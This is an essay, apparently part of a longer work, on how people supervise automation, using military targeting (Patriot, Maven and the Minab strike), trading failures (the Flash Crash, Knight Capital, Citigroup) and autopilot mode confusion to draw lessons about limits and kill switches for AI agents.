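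The Royal Air Force's inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for that category covered many missiles from around the world, and nobody had narrowed them to the ones Iraq might have. The equipment that identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. The battery had no wider picture of the air battle because its communications equipment was still in transit. Its crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained mainly to recognise generic threats and had little practice at spotting false alarms.

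In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, traced the failures partly to how the Army operated Patriot. The system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks its designers had in mind. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles.

The ratio of friendly flights to missiles affects how often Patriot's alarms are right. Suppose it mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, an error rate invented for illustration. With 41,000 friendly flights, it raises about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms are false. With 1,000 friendly flights and 1,000 missiles, practically every alarm would be real, and the same operator could trust the same software and almost always be right.

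People thus exercised judgment years before the war, when they chose the categories, the degree of automation and the training, and again at the last minute, when a crew had to fire or hold. They exercised far too little in the weeks between, when someone could have adapted the system to the war it was in. A fixed rule for checking the agent's work would not have solved this problem, because the battery was working as its designers intended.

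The second shootdown involved a misunderstanding about what an order would do. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the batteries kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss. When a track resembling a ballistic missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently to prepare them. The system was set to fire automatically, so it fired.

### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

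The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform from the data company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven combined data from many sources, identified high-priority targets and helped to choose weapons.

*Newsweek* reported in November that Maven had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the system suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The numbers are similar, but the targets suggested and the targets struck may not be the same, because people could have rejected suggestions or drawn targets from older lists.

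Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported a warning from critics at a Washington hearing that targeting may outrun people's ability to check it. A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't establish the critics' point, because it is the gap between strikes and not the time spent on each. If every target had two hours of review on the day, about 83 would be under review at any moment, a staffing problem that is perhaps solvable. Planners could also have reviewed fixed sites long before the war. Four hours of an analyst's time for each of 1,000 targets is 4,000 hours, or ten working days for a team of 50.

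At that average rate, no one person could have carefully reviewed every strike. A commander who personally approved all of them, without sleeping, would have had less than a minute and a half for each, and so must have relied on other people's checks or approved targets in batches. The quality of those checks depended on how many analysts there were, what they looked at and how often they rejected a target, none of which can be worked out from the number of strikes.

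### The school in Minab

On that first day, American missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to KEYT, an American broadcaster, while a UN mission reported 157 deaths.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. The school had its own website.

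Reports of what went wrong emphasise different failures:

| Account | What went wrong |
| --- | --- |
| *New York Times* and *Washington Post*, March | Outdated data, with a probable intelligence error on the target list |
| CNN, July | Officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence |
| *Los Angeles Times* | Analyst's note about changes at the site went unseen; systems were not connected |
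| Bloomberg, September | Old intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI; Maven had recommended the site |

The March reports drew on a preliminary military inquiry. The Washington Post (2026) spoke to more than a dozen people. The New York Times (2026) wrote that investigators were examining whether AI had contributed, and that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. According to The Decoder's summary, however, Claude suggested targets, so the accounts disagree about the model's basic function.

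*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites CNN's sources, who said that the warnings were part of the platform for developing targets and that officials had bypassed them for "expediency". Bloomberg's account relies on officials who described an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that account, but its headline overstates AI's role, since AI is one of several causes listed.

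These accounts may all be true. An analyst could have noticed the wall without the note ever reaching the target file. Maven could then have drawn on that file to recommend the site. A warning could have shown that the intelligence was old, but people skipped the check to save time and someone approved the strike. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final call (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Even if he is right, a person approving an attack on what the file described as a naval base would have had the same difficulty as the task force commander in 1988. The 2003 rule about 30 expected civilian deaths wouldn't have helped either, because the estimate would have come from the same file.

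If CNN's sources are right, the decision to let people bypass re-verification most needed senior attention. It applied to many targets at once and set a limit on how the force would fight, so it was strategic by the definition used here, although it may have felt like a way to keep to the schedule. The stale record had an even longer horizon, because it did no harm for about a decade before someone used it to aim a missile.

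The Pentagon had still not released the inquiry's findings by 26 November, according to *Newsweek*. Investigators had sent them to Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, in April. In a network report carried by KEYT, an official said the delay was due to the need to investigate further, because the failures went back years. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school, but that the administration had not directly accepted blame. Until the Pentagon releases the findings, accounts of how much Maven contributed will rest on anonymous sources.

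### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, is the Pentagon's main rule on machines that use force. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected.

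The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper to the effect that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, setting or function. People exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then operate without manual control. A separate Congressional Research Service note (2026) states that the requirement does not put a human in the loop. The directive's text supports that reading over the Pentagon's statement to NOTUS, which says the directive maintains that a human operator has "always been in the loop".

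The directive therefore divides decisions much as mission command does. People set the purpose and limits, and the weapon handles the engagement. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else to stop or get further input from an operator. Many AI agents could use the same rule. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development, and three must also give approval before the forces receive them.

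Some weapons skip that senior review, including operator-supervised systems that strike missiles and other equipment to defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption is understandable because nobody can deliberate over each incoming missile. But a Patriot battery was doing roughly this job in 2003, and its failures came from the kind of design and training choices that a senior review might question.

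The directive also does not cover systems that are not weapons. Maven recommends targets for people to approve, so it presumably falls outside the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this boundary is out of date and that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the president signed on 5 June, ordered an updated directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that a hurried update might shorten testing or limit the judgment of commanders and operators. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense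 bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

The deadline passed on 3 September. No new version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text is presumably still in force. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of any change, so a quiet revision is unlikely, though the public might not hear of one at once. Even a version that covered targeting software would need to deal with the records the software uses. Maven could pass every test of whether it works as intended while its files still listed a school as part of a naval base.

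## How is trading supervised when machines outpace people?

Trading programs on a stock exchange send and cancel orders within thousandths of a second, so a price has often changed before a person finishes reading it. No number of analysts could approve these trades one by one, whereas a military staff can review every target, even at a thousand strikes a day, if it has enough analysts or starts early enough. Financial firms have had to find other ways to control trades, and regulators have published unusually detailed accounts of the times when those controls failed.

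### Parent and child orders

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 500,000 shares in one company. If it offers them all at once, buyers will lower their bids. A trader therefore enters a "parent order", which specifies the stock, the number of shares, and usually a lowest acceptable price and a deadline. An algorithm splits this into "child orders" of perhaps 200 shares each and determines when to send each one and to which exchange. That makes 2,500 child orders, or about one every nine seconds over a trading day of six and a half hours.

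The trader also chooses how the algorithm paces its sales. It can aim for the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all the day's trades weighted by trade size, by selling more in the hours when trading is usually heavy. Or it can sell a fixed percentage of the actual trading volume at the time.

This closely resembles the proposal for AI agents, in which a person decides what to do and a machine works out how, but finance has also delegated much of the decision about what to do. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which sets standards for firms that trade by algorithm, distinguishes algorithms that decide what to buy or sell from algorithms that carry out the decision. Where a firm uses both, its people decide which strategies may run and within which limits.

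One person could just about click "approve" every nine seconds, but would have no time to think about each decision. A large broker also has thousands of parent orders running at once, and waiting for approval would leave the algorithm working from an old price. So people set limits before trading starts, and automatic stops enforce them.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indexes that were already down about 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures, traced the fall partly to a single large order in their joint report. An investment firm was selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, futures on the S&P 500 index worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its portfolio against falling share prices. Its algorithm was set to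 sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

That instruction works if heavy trading means there are plenty of willing buyers. On that afternoon, heavy trading often came from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, passing the same contracts among themselves. Sixteen of their accounts did almost a third of the day's trading while rarely holding more than about 3,000 contracts. Each resale added to the volume, and the algorithm sold faster in response.

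Between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m., E-mini volume was ten times its average level, as FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee* reports. The algorithm finished the order in about 20 minutes, but would have taken more than three hours at average volume. The firm had taken over five hours to make an earlier sale of the same size, using some manual trading and algorithms that also took account of price and time.

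CME, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, denied that this order was to blame. In a response quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it called the order a legitimate hedge and pointed out that 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the order ran. The second figure doesn't help CME much, because an algorithm with a 9% target will end up at around 9% whatever it does to the price. A better defence is that, according to the joint report, the algorithm sold more than half of the contracts after the price had hit its low and was rising again. The order probably made a falling market worse, but it can't explain the whole fall.

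At 2:45 p.m. the drop triggered CME's "stop logic", which halts trading for five seconds to keep cascading automatic sell orders from driving the price down too far. CME Group (2010) says the pause led to the rally by letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, according to FIA, though far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. The timing fits CME's explanation, but prices might have recovered anyway. The pause didn't cover individual shares, some of which kept falling and briefly traded at a penny.

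People at the investment firm decided to sell, chose the amount, and set the pace at 9% of trading volume with no minimum price. The algorithm decided only when to send each of the smaller orders that made up the sale, and it worked as designed. To the extent that the sale caused the crash, the fault was in the instruction. A human trader who knew that the purpose was to limit losses would probably have slowed down as buyers disappeared, but the algorithm had been given only the percentage and not the purpose.

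### Knight Capital

Two years later, Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million even though its customers' orders were sensible. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss back nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function in its order router, but left the code on its servers. The router splits parent orders into child orders and sends them out. Power Peg used a counter to add up the shares traded and stop the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which now had no way to stop. In July 2012 Knight installed new router code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and no second person checked the installation.

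On the morning of 1 August, the eighth server began sending child orders without end. Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of trading.

Knight's staff could have caught the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. If the positions grew at a steady rate, the account passed that limit within the first second. Passing it had no effect because Knight hadn't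 connected the limit to the router. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit either, so staff had to know it already.

The router kept trading while the technology team looked for the fault. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedures for when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

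An automatic stop could have given the broker's staff time to investigate, without needing to identify the fault itself. The SEC suggests a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A broker should never sell more shares than its customers asked it to, and a program can check that without judgment.

People decided what to trade, and the router split and timed the orders. The fault was in the execution, but it came from people's decisions about maintaining the software, and people then missed several chances to catch it in review. Moving the counter in 2005 was much like choosing a database layout with one address per customer. It was a small technical choice that did no visible harm for seven years, and checking each day's trading would not have revealed the problem before the day it caused the failure.

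### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the box for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of shares worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gives an almost minute-by-minute account.

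The trader did check the size of the order. The field the trader looked at normally showed the basket's true value, but its data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Like the approval of the *Vincennes*'s attack, this check added no independent information, because the displayed figure was just the number the trader had typed, with a minus sign.

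A pop-up then showed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft, and the trader overrode them all without scrolling through the list. A final box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

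| What happened to the basket | Number of stock orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trader created it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system rejected more | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended more once selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest stayed active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

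In the meantime the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended. The trader had chosen a VWAP algorithm that would spread the sales over the rest of the day, so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion order by the time the trader cancelled it, after about 14 minutes. A faster algorithm would have sold more in that time.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07, eleven minutes after placing the order, because another screen showed Citigroup's risk moving the wrong way. Neither of the two teams responsible for monitoring had raised the alarm. One was covering for colleagues on leave and answering clients' questions about the falling market, without realising that its own firm was selling. The other sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

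The execution algorithm worked as Citigroup expected, but the instruction was wrong and the review failed twice, first at the pop-ups and then at the monitoring desks.

Even a very crude hard limit can stop the worst errors. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket from 2013, but nobody had extended it to London. By 2022 the limit was $4 billion, nearly 70 times what the London trader meant to sell. It would still have stopped the mistaken basket, which was more than 100 times the limit.

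Another of Citigroup's controls, which suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order began, had become too loose. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed it again until after the 2022 error. Changing a threshold takes a moment, but this change applied to every order that went through the system for more than two years.

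### Limits, kill switches and circuit breakers

When Knight suffered its losses, the SEC already had a rule meant to prevent them. Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or appear erroneous or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

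Knight had carried out such a review and concluded that it complied. In the review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million, the first penalty under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

The European standards, which supplement MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, are more specific. Britain has kept a version of them since leaving the EU.

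| When it applies | What a firm must do |
| --- | --- |
| Before an algorithm goes live | Set limits on the number of instruments and exchanges, the price, value and number of orders, and the positions |
| Before each order leaves the firm | Block orders outside set prices, values or volumes, and excessive numbers of messages |
| After a set number of repeated executions | Disable the system automatically until a designated person restarts it |
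| During trading | Have both the trader and an independent risk team monitor it, with alerts within five seconds |
| In an emergency | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders at once (the "kill functionality") |
| Every year | Assess and validate the algorithms and controls, audit the result, and get senior managers' approval |

Controls that must act within seconds are automatic, and people mainly handle the slower ones, an arrangement consistent with the theory of nested feedback loops. The kill functionality cancels orders that nobody has yet accepted, but it can't reverse completed trades. If Knight had stopped its router after ten minutes, it would still have owned the shares it had bought by then.

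Exchanges have their own circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone. Within weeks of the Flash Crash, the SEC was working with exchanges on pauses for individual shares. The first version, described in Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*, halted trading in a share if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. Price bands have since replaced it. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading across the whole US market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020.

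The right length for a trading pause depends on who has to use it. Five seconds is plenty for a program to recalculate its orders, and perhaps enough for a trader who is already watching the screen, but it is too short for anyone to find out what has happened. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of the advisory committee that studied the crash thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after a major news event.

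### What regulators have found since

In August 2025 the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reported on ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they left the firm, and many ran these on an internal server to block any order that breached them. The weaknesses were mostly in slower work. Some firms had simplistic simulations, out-of-date policies, or no clear owner for a control. Some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the people running them. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) says the regulator asked two of the firms to attest that they were fixing the problems.

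This is a small sample, and the FCA published only general observations, but the pattern matches Knight and Citigroup, where only a periodic review could have caught the oldest mistakes. Financial firms seem to have become fairly good at stopping a bad order within a second, but less good at noticing that a control has been missing for nine years.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reached a similar view of order controls after a 2024 review. According to its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), most firms have these controls, but practices differ and aren't always robust. The briefing, which is non-binding guidance, also warns that small adjustments to an algorithm can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It suggests firms consider retesting whenever they retrain a machine-learning component.

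Regulators appear to have published little on trading by AI agents. When it announced the briefing, ESMA (2026) noted the extended use of artificial intelligence in algorithmic trading. Under the briefing's definitions, a program is trading by algorithm if it sets the price, quantity or timing of an order, even if a trader has to authorise every order. It isn't if it only points out an opportunity to a trader and the execution isn't algorithmic either. So if an AI agent proposes selling 5,000 shares at 10:15 and a person approves it, the rules on algorithmic trading apply. That seems right, since the person who approves the order may have contributed nothing to the decision.

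ESMA also holds a firm fully responsible for algorithms it buys from others. This could be demanding for firms that use AI agents, because most will build them on an outside laboratory's model. The FCA had already found that some firms using third-party algorithms had a limited understanding of how the suppliers had developed them.

### What carries over to AI agents

None of the three firms had chosen a bad strategy. Two wanted to hedge a risk and the third was filling customers' orders. The failures came from a pacing rule, a piece of old code and a number entered in the wrong box, all of which count as tactical under the usual division. Hard limits might have helped, but keeping strategic decisions for people would not have.

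Hard limits transfer quite easily to AI agents when the thing being limited can be counted. The firm with the database could cap the agent's spending, the emails it sends to customers and the records it deletes in an hour, and could block all deletions from the old database until someone lifts the cap. Knight's experience suggests enforcing these caps outside the agent and having them stop the work, since a limit that is only displayed on a screen depends on someone reading it. Automatic pauses should transfer too. An agent that has retried the same failing command 50 times could stop until a named person restarts it, which would let the supervisor look for the cause while nothing is running.

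Stopping halfway may cause more trouble for an agent than for a trading algorithm. A paused parent order leaves some shares unsold, while a paused database migration could leave new orders in one database and the records of the customers who placed them in the other. The European standards require firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorder in the market. A similar requirement for the migration would mean planning stopping points at which either database could run the business on its own.

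The bigger difference is that every trade has a price and a quantity. A firm can add up thousands of positions into a single amount of money at risk and update it every second, using prices from the market rather than from the algorithm it is checking. This total is close to Crossman's measure of the resources a subordinate can commit. Most delegated work has no such total. For example, changing every customer's address to the same one costs nothing, deletes nothing and takes a single command, so it would stay within every cap in the previous example.

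Trading losses also become visible quickly. Citigroup's trader saw the problem in eleven minutes, and a firm with unwanted shares can usually sell them within days and know what the mistake cost. The firm with the single-address layout won't learn of its mistake until spring.

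## Why do pilots lose track of what the autopilot is doing?

The Citigroup trader typed the right number into the wrong box. Airline pilots can make a similar mistake, because a number on an autopilot's control panel can mean different things depending on how they have set the panel. Yet pilots ought to be unusually good supervisors, since they have years of training, normally work in pairs, and sit in front of the instruments for the whole flight.

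### Targets and modes

A crew delegates flying by giving the automation a target, such as an altitude, a heading or a speed, and a mode, which determines what the system does with that target. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes how this works on the Boeing 737-300. For a long, predictable stretch, pilots type in a whole route with its altitudes and speeds, and the flight management system follows it from one target to the next. If air traffic control suddenly wants a different heading, the pilots dial it in on a simpler panel and press the button for a mode that will use it. The system offers at least five ways of changing altitude. Small labels on the flight displays show which modes are active.

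Mode confusion is a gap between what the supervisor believes they have delegated and what the system is doing. Sometimes the pilot causes it by selecting the wrong mode or forgetting to select one. But the system also changes modes by itself, for example when it reaches a target altitude or when the aircraft is about to leave its safe range of speeds. A pilot who asks for too steep a climb may find that the autopilot has abandoned the requested rate of climb to maintain speed. Nobody pressed anything, so the pilot has no particular reason to look at the mode label.

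Sarter and Woods argue that automatic changes alter what counts as a mistake. When a machine changed only in response to its operator, the operator had to do something wrong to get into trouble. Now that a machine can change on its own, the operator can also get into trouble by failing to step in.

### What pilots knew about their own autopilots

An earlier survey by the psychologist Earl Wiener found that about 55% of experienced Boeing 757 pilots were still sometimes surprised by the automation, and about 20% said they didn't understand some of its modes or features. Sarter and Woods sent similar questions to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and asked for actual incidents. The 135 who replied gave 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded and 38 of confusion about how the system calculated a descent. Only 15% of the pilots responded, and those with incidents to report were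 presumably more likely to do so, so the survey can't establish how common these surprises were.

The researchers also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews picked up the basic procedures quickly, but even late in training many couldn't explain how the parts of the system worked together.

For their main experiment, Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training. The researchers built the flight around situations that had confused pilots in the earlier studies.

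| Task | Result among the 20 pilots |
| --- | --- |
| Routine work, such as changing the route | Fewer than 6 had any difficulty |
| Explain how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 16 left out disconnecting the throttle, which would have pushed the power back up |
| Explain how to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |
| Predict the two main mode labels during takeoff | 5 expected both |
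| Activate a mode after entering a new target | 7 forgot at least once, including 5 of the 6 trainees |

When the researchers cut off the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, the beam's indicator vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display, which suggests that a missing symbol is a poor warning.

Several of these results come from questions pilots answered at the controls, and they might have done better or worse in an actual emergency. The experiment is also weak evidence of how often flights get into trouble, because the situations it tested were rare. Pilots mostly managed by sticking to a few modes they knew well. At low altitude, where there is little time, the experienced pilots tended to choose the simpler panel. Relying on familiar modes works until something forces pilots into one they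 seldom use, and they may not know beforehand that they don't understand it. "I never knew that I did not know this," one pilot said afterwards.

### Finding the confusion on paper

In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a way to look for such gaps before anyone flies the aircraft. It needs two models. The first lists every state the machine can be in and every event that moves it from one state to another. The second lists the states the user believes the machine can be in, based on the manual, the training and the display, and how the user expects the same events to move the machine between them.

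The check starts both models in matching states and applies each possible event to both. It records each resulting pair of states and continues from every new pair until no more appear. If it reaches a pair where the machine's mode differs from the mode in the user's model, even a perfectly attentive user can end up confused. The check also finds mode changes that users can trigger without knowing it, and ones they expect but can't get.

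A crash at Bangalore in 1990 can serve as a simplified example. By Sarter and Woods's account, which relies on press coverage, the pilot of an Airbus A320 dialled in a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. That put the autopilot into "open descent", with the engines at idle. Outside the 200-foot zone, dialling alone would not have changed the mode. Suppose the pilot's model leaves out the zone:

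| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Descending at a chosen rate | Descending at a chosen rate |
| Aircraft comes within 200 feet of its target | Levelling off | Descending at a chosen rate |
| Pilot dials in a lower altitude | Open descent, engines at idle | Descending at a chosen rate |

A user's model can be simpler than the machine, so the second row need not matter. It would be harmless if the knob had the same effect in both of the autopilot's states, but the effect differs, which makes the third row dangerous. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover. A designer who saw this table could remove the mode change, make the zone obvious on the display, or teach pilots about it.

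A proof of this kind covers only the models it uses. A user's model built from the manual describes a pilot who has read and remembered all of it, so a design can pass the check and still confuse a tired pilot. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews later uses of these methods, which require a model small enough to analyze.

### Air Inter 148

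On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. Its autopilot could hold either a vertical speed, in feet per minute, or a flight path angle, in degrees. Pilots set both with the same knob, read both in the same window, and switched between the two modes with a button. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, a descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The name of the active mode appeared near the digits.

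The crew had prepared for a different approach and changed plans late. The captain correctly worked out that the new approach needed a 3.3-degree descent, while a controller gave the crew headings to steer. The airline's procedure was to switch to the angle mode before turning towards the runway, but the same button also changed how the autopilot steered left and right. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) suggests that the captain may have delayed the switch because the existing mode made the controller's headings easier to follow.

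The descent began at 18:19:39 and soon settled at about 3,300 feet a minute. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, a 3.3-degree descent would have been about 800 feet a minute. After half a minute the captain noticed that the speed was rising and extended the airbrakes, which addressed the speed but not the steep descent causing it. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway, and the co-pilot didn't make the routine check on the descent, which was to call out the minimum heights at two set distances. The aircraft hit the mountain 58 seconds after the descent began.

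The investigators established that the plane had descended abnormally fast and that the crew hadn't corrected it. They considered it almost certain that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, but couldn't establish how the wrong setting was made. They thought it quite probable that the captain forgot to change modes, pressed the wrong button, or meant to stay in vertical speed mode and mechanically set the number from the briefing. They didn't rule out a fault in the button or in the transmission of the number, but thought it very improbable.

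Airbus later changed the display to show a vertical speed as "-3300", which made the two instructions look different where the pilot entered them.

The aircraft also lacked a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is in danger of hitting the ground. Air Inter had tried the equipment in 1976 and 1977, about 15 years before the crash, and rejected it mainly because of frequent false alarms. French rules didn't require it. The commission rated the airline's training programme highly overall but thought it spent too little time on normal use of the aircraft, even though accidents on this generation of aircraft seemed to come more from misuse of working systems than from breakdowns.

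### Nagoya and San Francisco

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying the approach to Nagoya by hand. According to the official Japanese inquiry, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the first officer accidentally triggered a lever that selected "go-around", the mode for abandoning a landing, and increased the thrust. The crew then switched on the autopilot with that mode still active. The first officer pushed the nose down, on the captain's instructions, while the autopilot adjusted the tail to bring the nose up. The aircraft eventually climbed steeply, stalled and crashed. Seven of the 271 people aboard survived, according to the NTSB (1994), the US accident investigation agency.

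FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport* reports that the commission faulted the design of the flight-control computer as well as the pilots and their training. The crew had tried to overpower the autopilot instead of leaving go-around mode. Airbus had already recommended a modification that would disconnect the autopilot when a pilot pushed against it in that mode, but the airline hadn't yet fitted it to this aircraft.

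At San Francisco on 6 July 2013, the crew of an Asiana Boeing 777 believed the automatic throttle was maintaining their speed. The pilot flying had pulled the throttles back to idle to stop an unexpected climb, which put the automatic throttle into "hold". Cox, an NTSB investigator, explains that this mode lets the pilot adjust the thrust without switching the system off. The automatic throttle therefore stopped maintaining the speed. According to the NTSB's presentation, turning off both flight directors, which guide the pilot's steering, would have restored speed control, but the crew never had both off at once. By 90 feet, the aircraft had slowed to 110 knots. Three passengers died in the crash, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

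The NTSB found that the probable cause included the pilot's unintended deactivation of speed control and the crew's poor monitoring. It listed the complexity of the systems and Boeing's inadequate description of them as contributing factors. Asiana had argued that the throttle should have kept the aircraft at a safe speed even after a pilot put it in hold, according to WGBH (2014).

The automation probably worked as its makers intended in all three accidents, so tests of the automation alone would have found nothing wrong. Each cockpit also had instruments showing height and speed, which provided independent evidence of the problem. But a pilot who believes the autopilot is handling height or speed has less reason to look at them.

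### Out of the loop

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge anticipated much of this for industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the parts that the designers couldn't automate. The operator has to watch a process that rarely goes wrong and take over when it does. People are bad at watching such a process for long periods, and taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation, even though the operator has had less practice. Users of AI agents may lose skill in the same way. Bainbridge also noted that if a computer decides better or faster than a person, the person can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

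Experimenters call this being "out of the loop". In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make driving-route decisions with varying amounts of help from a computer, then made the help fail. People who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and were slower to decide for themselves. Those who had received intermediate help were less affected. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar pattern in a simulated weapons task. Participants who kept control over firing responded faster to a separate monitoring task than those who also handed over firing.

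*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 such experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it worsened people's awareness of the situation and their performance when the automation failed. The harm was most evident when automation went from helping people interpret information to choosing actions. This is a problem for any arrangement in which a person only sets the goal, because the automation then chooses all the actions.

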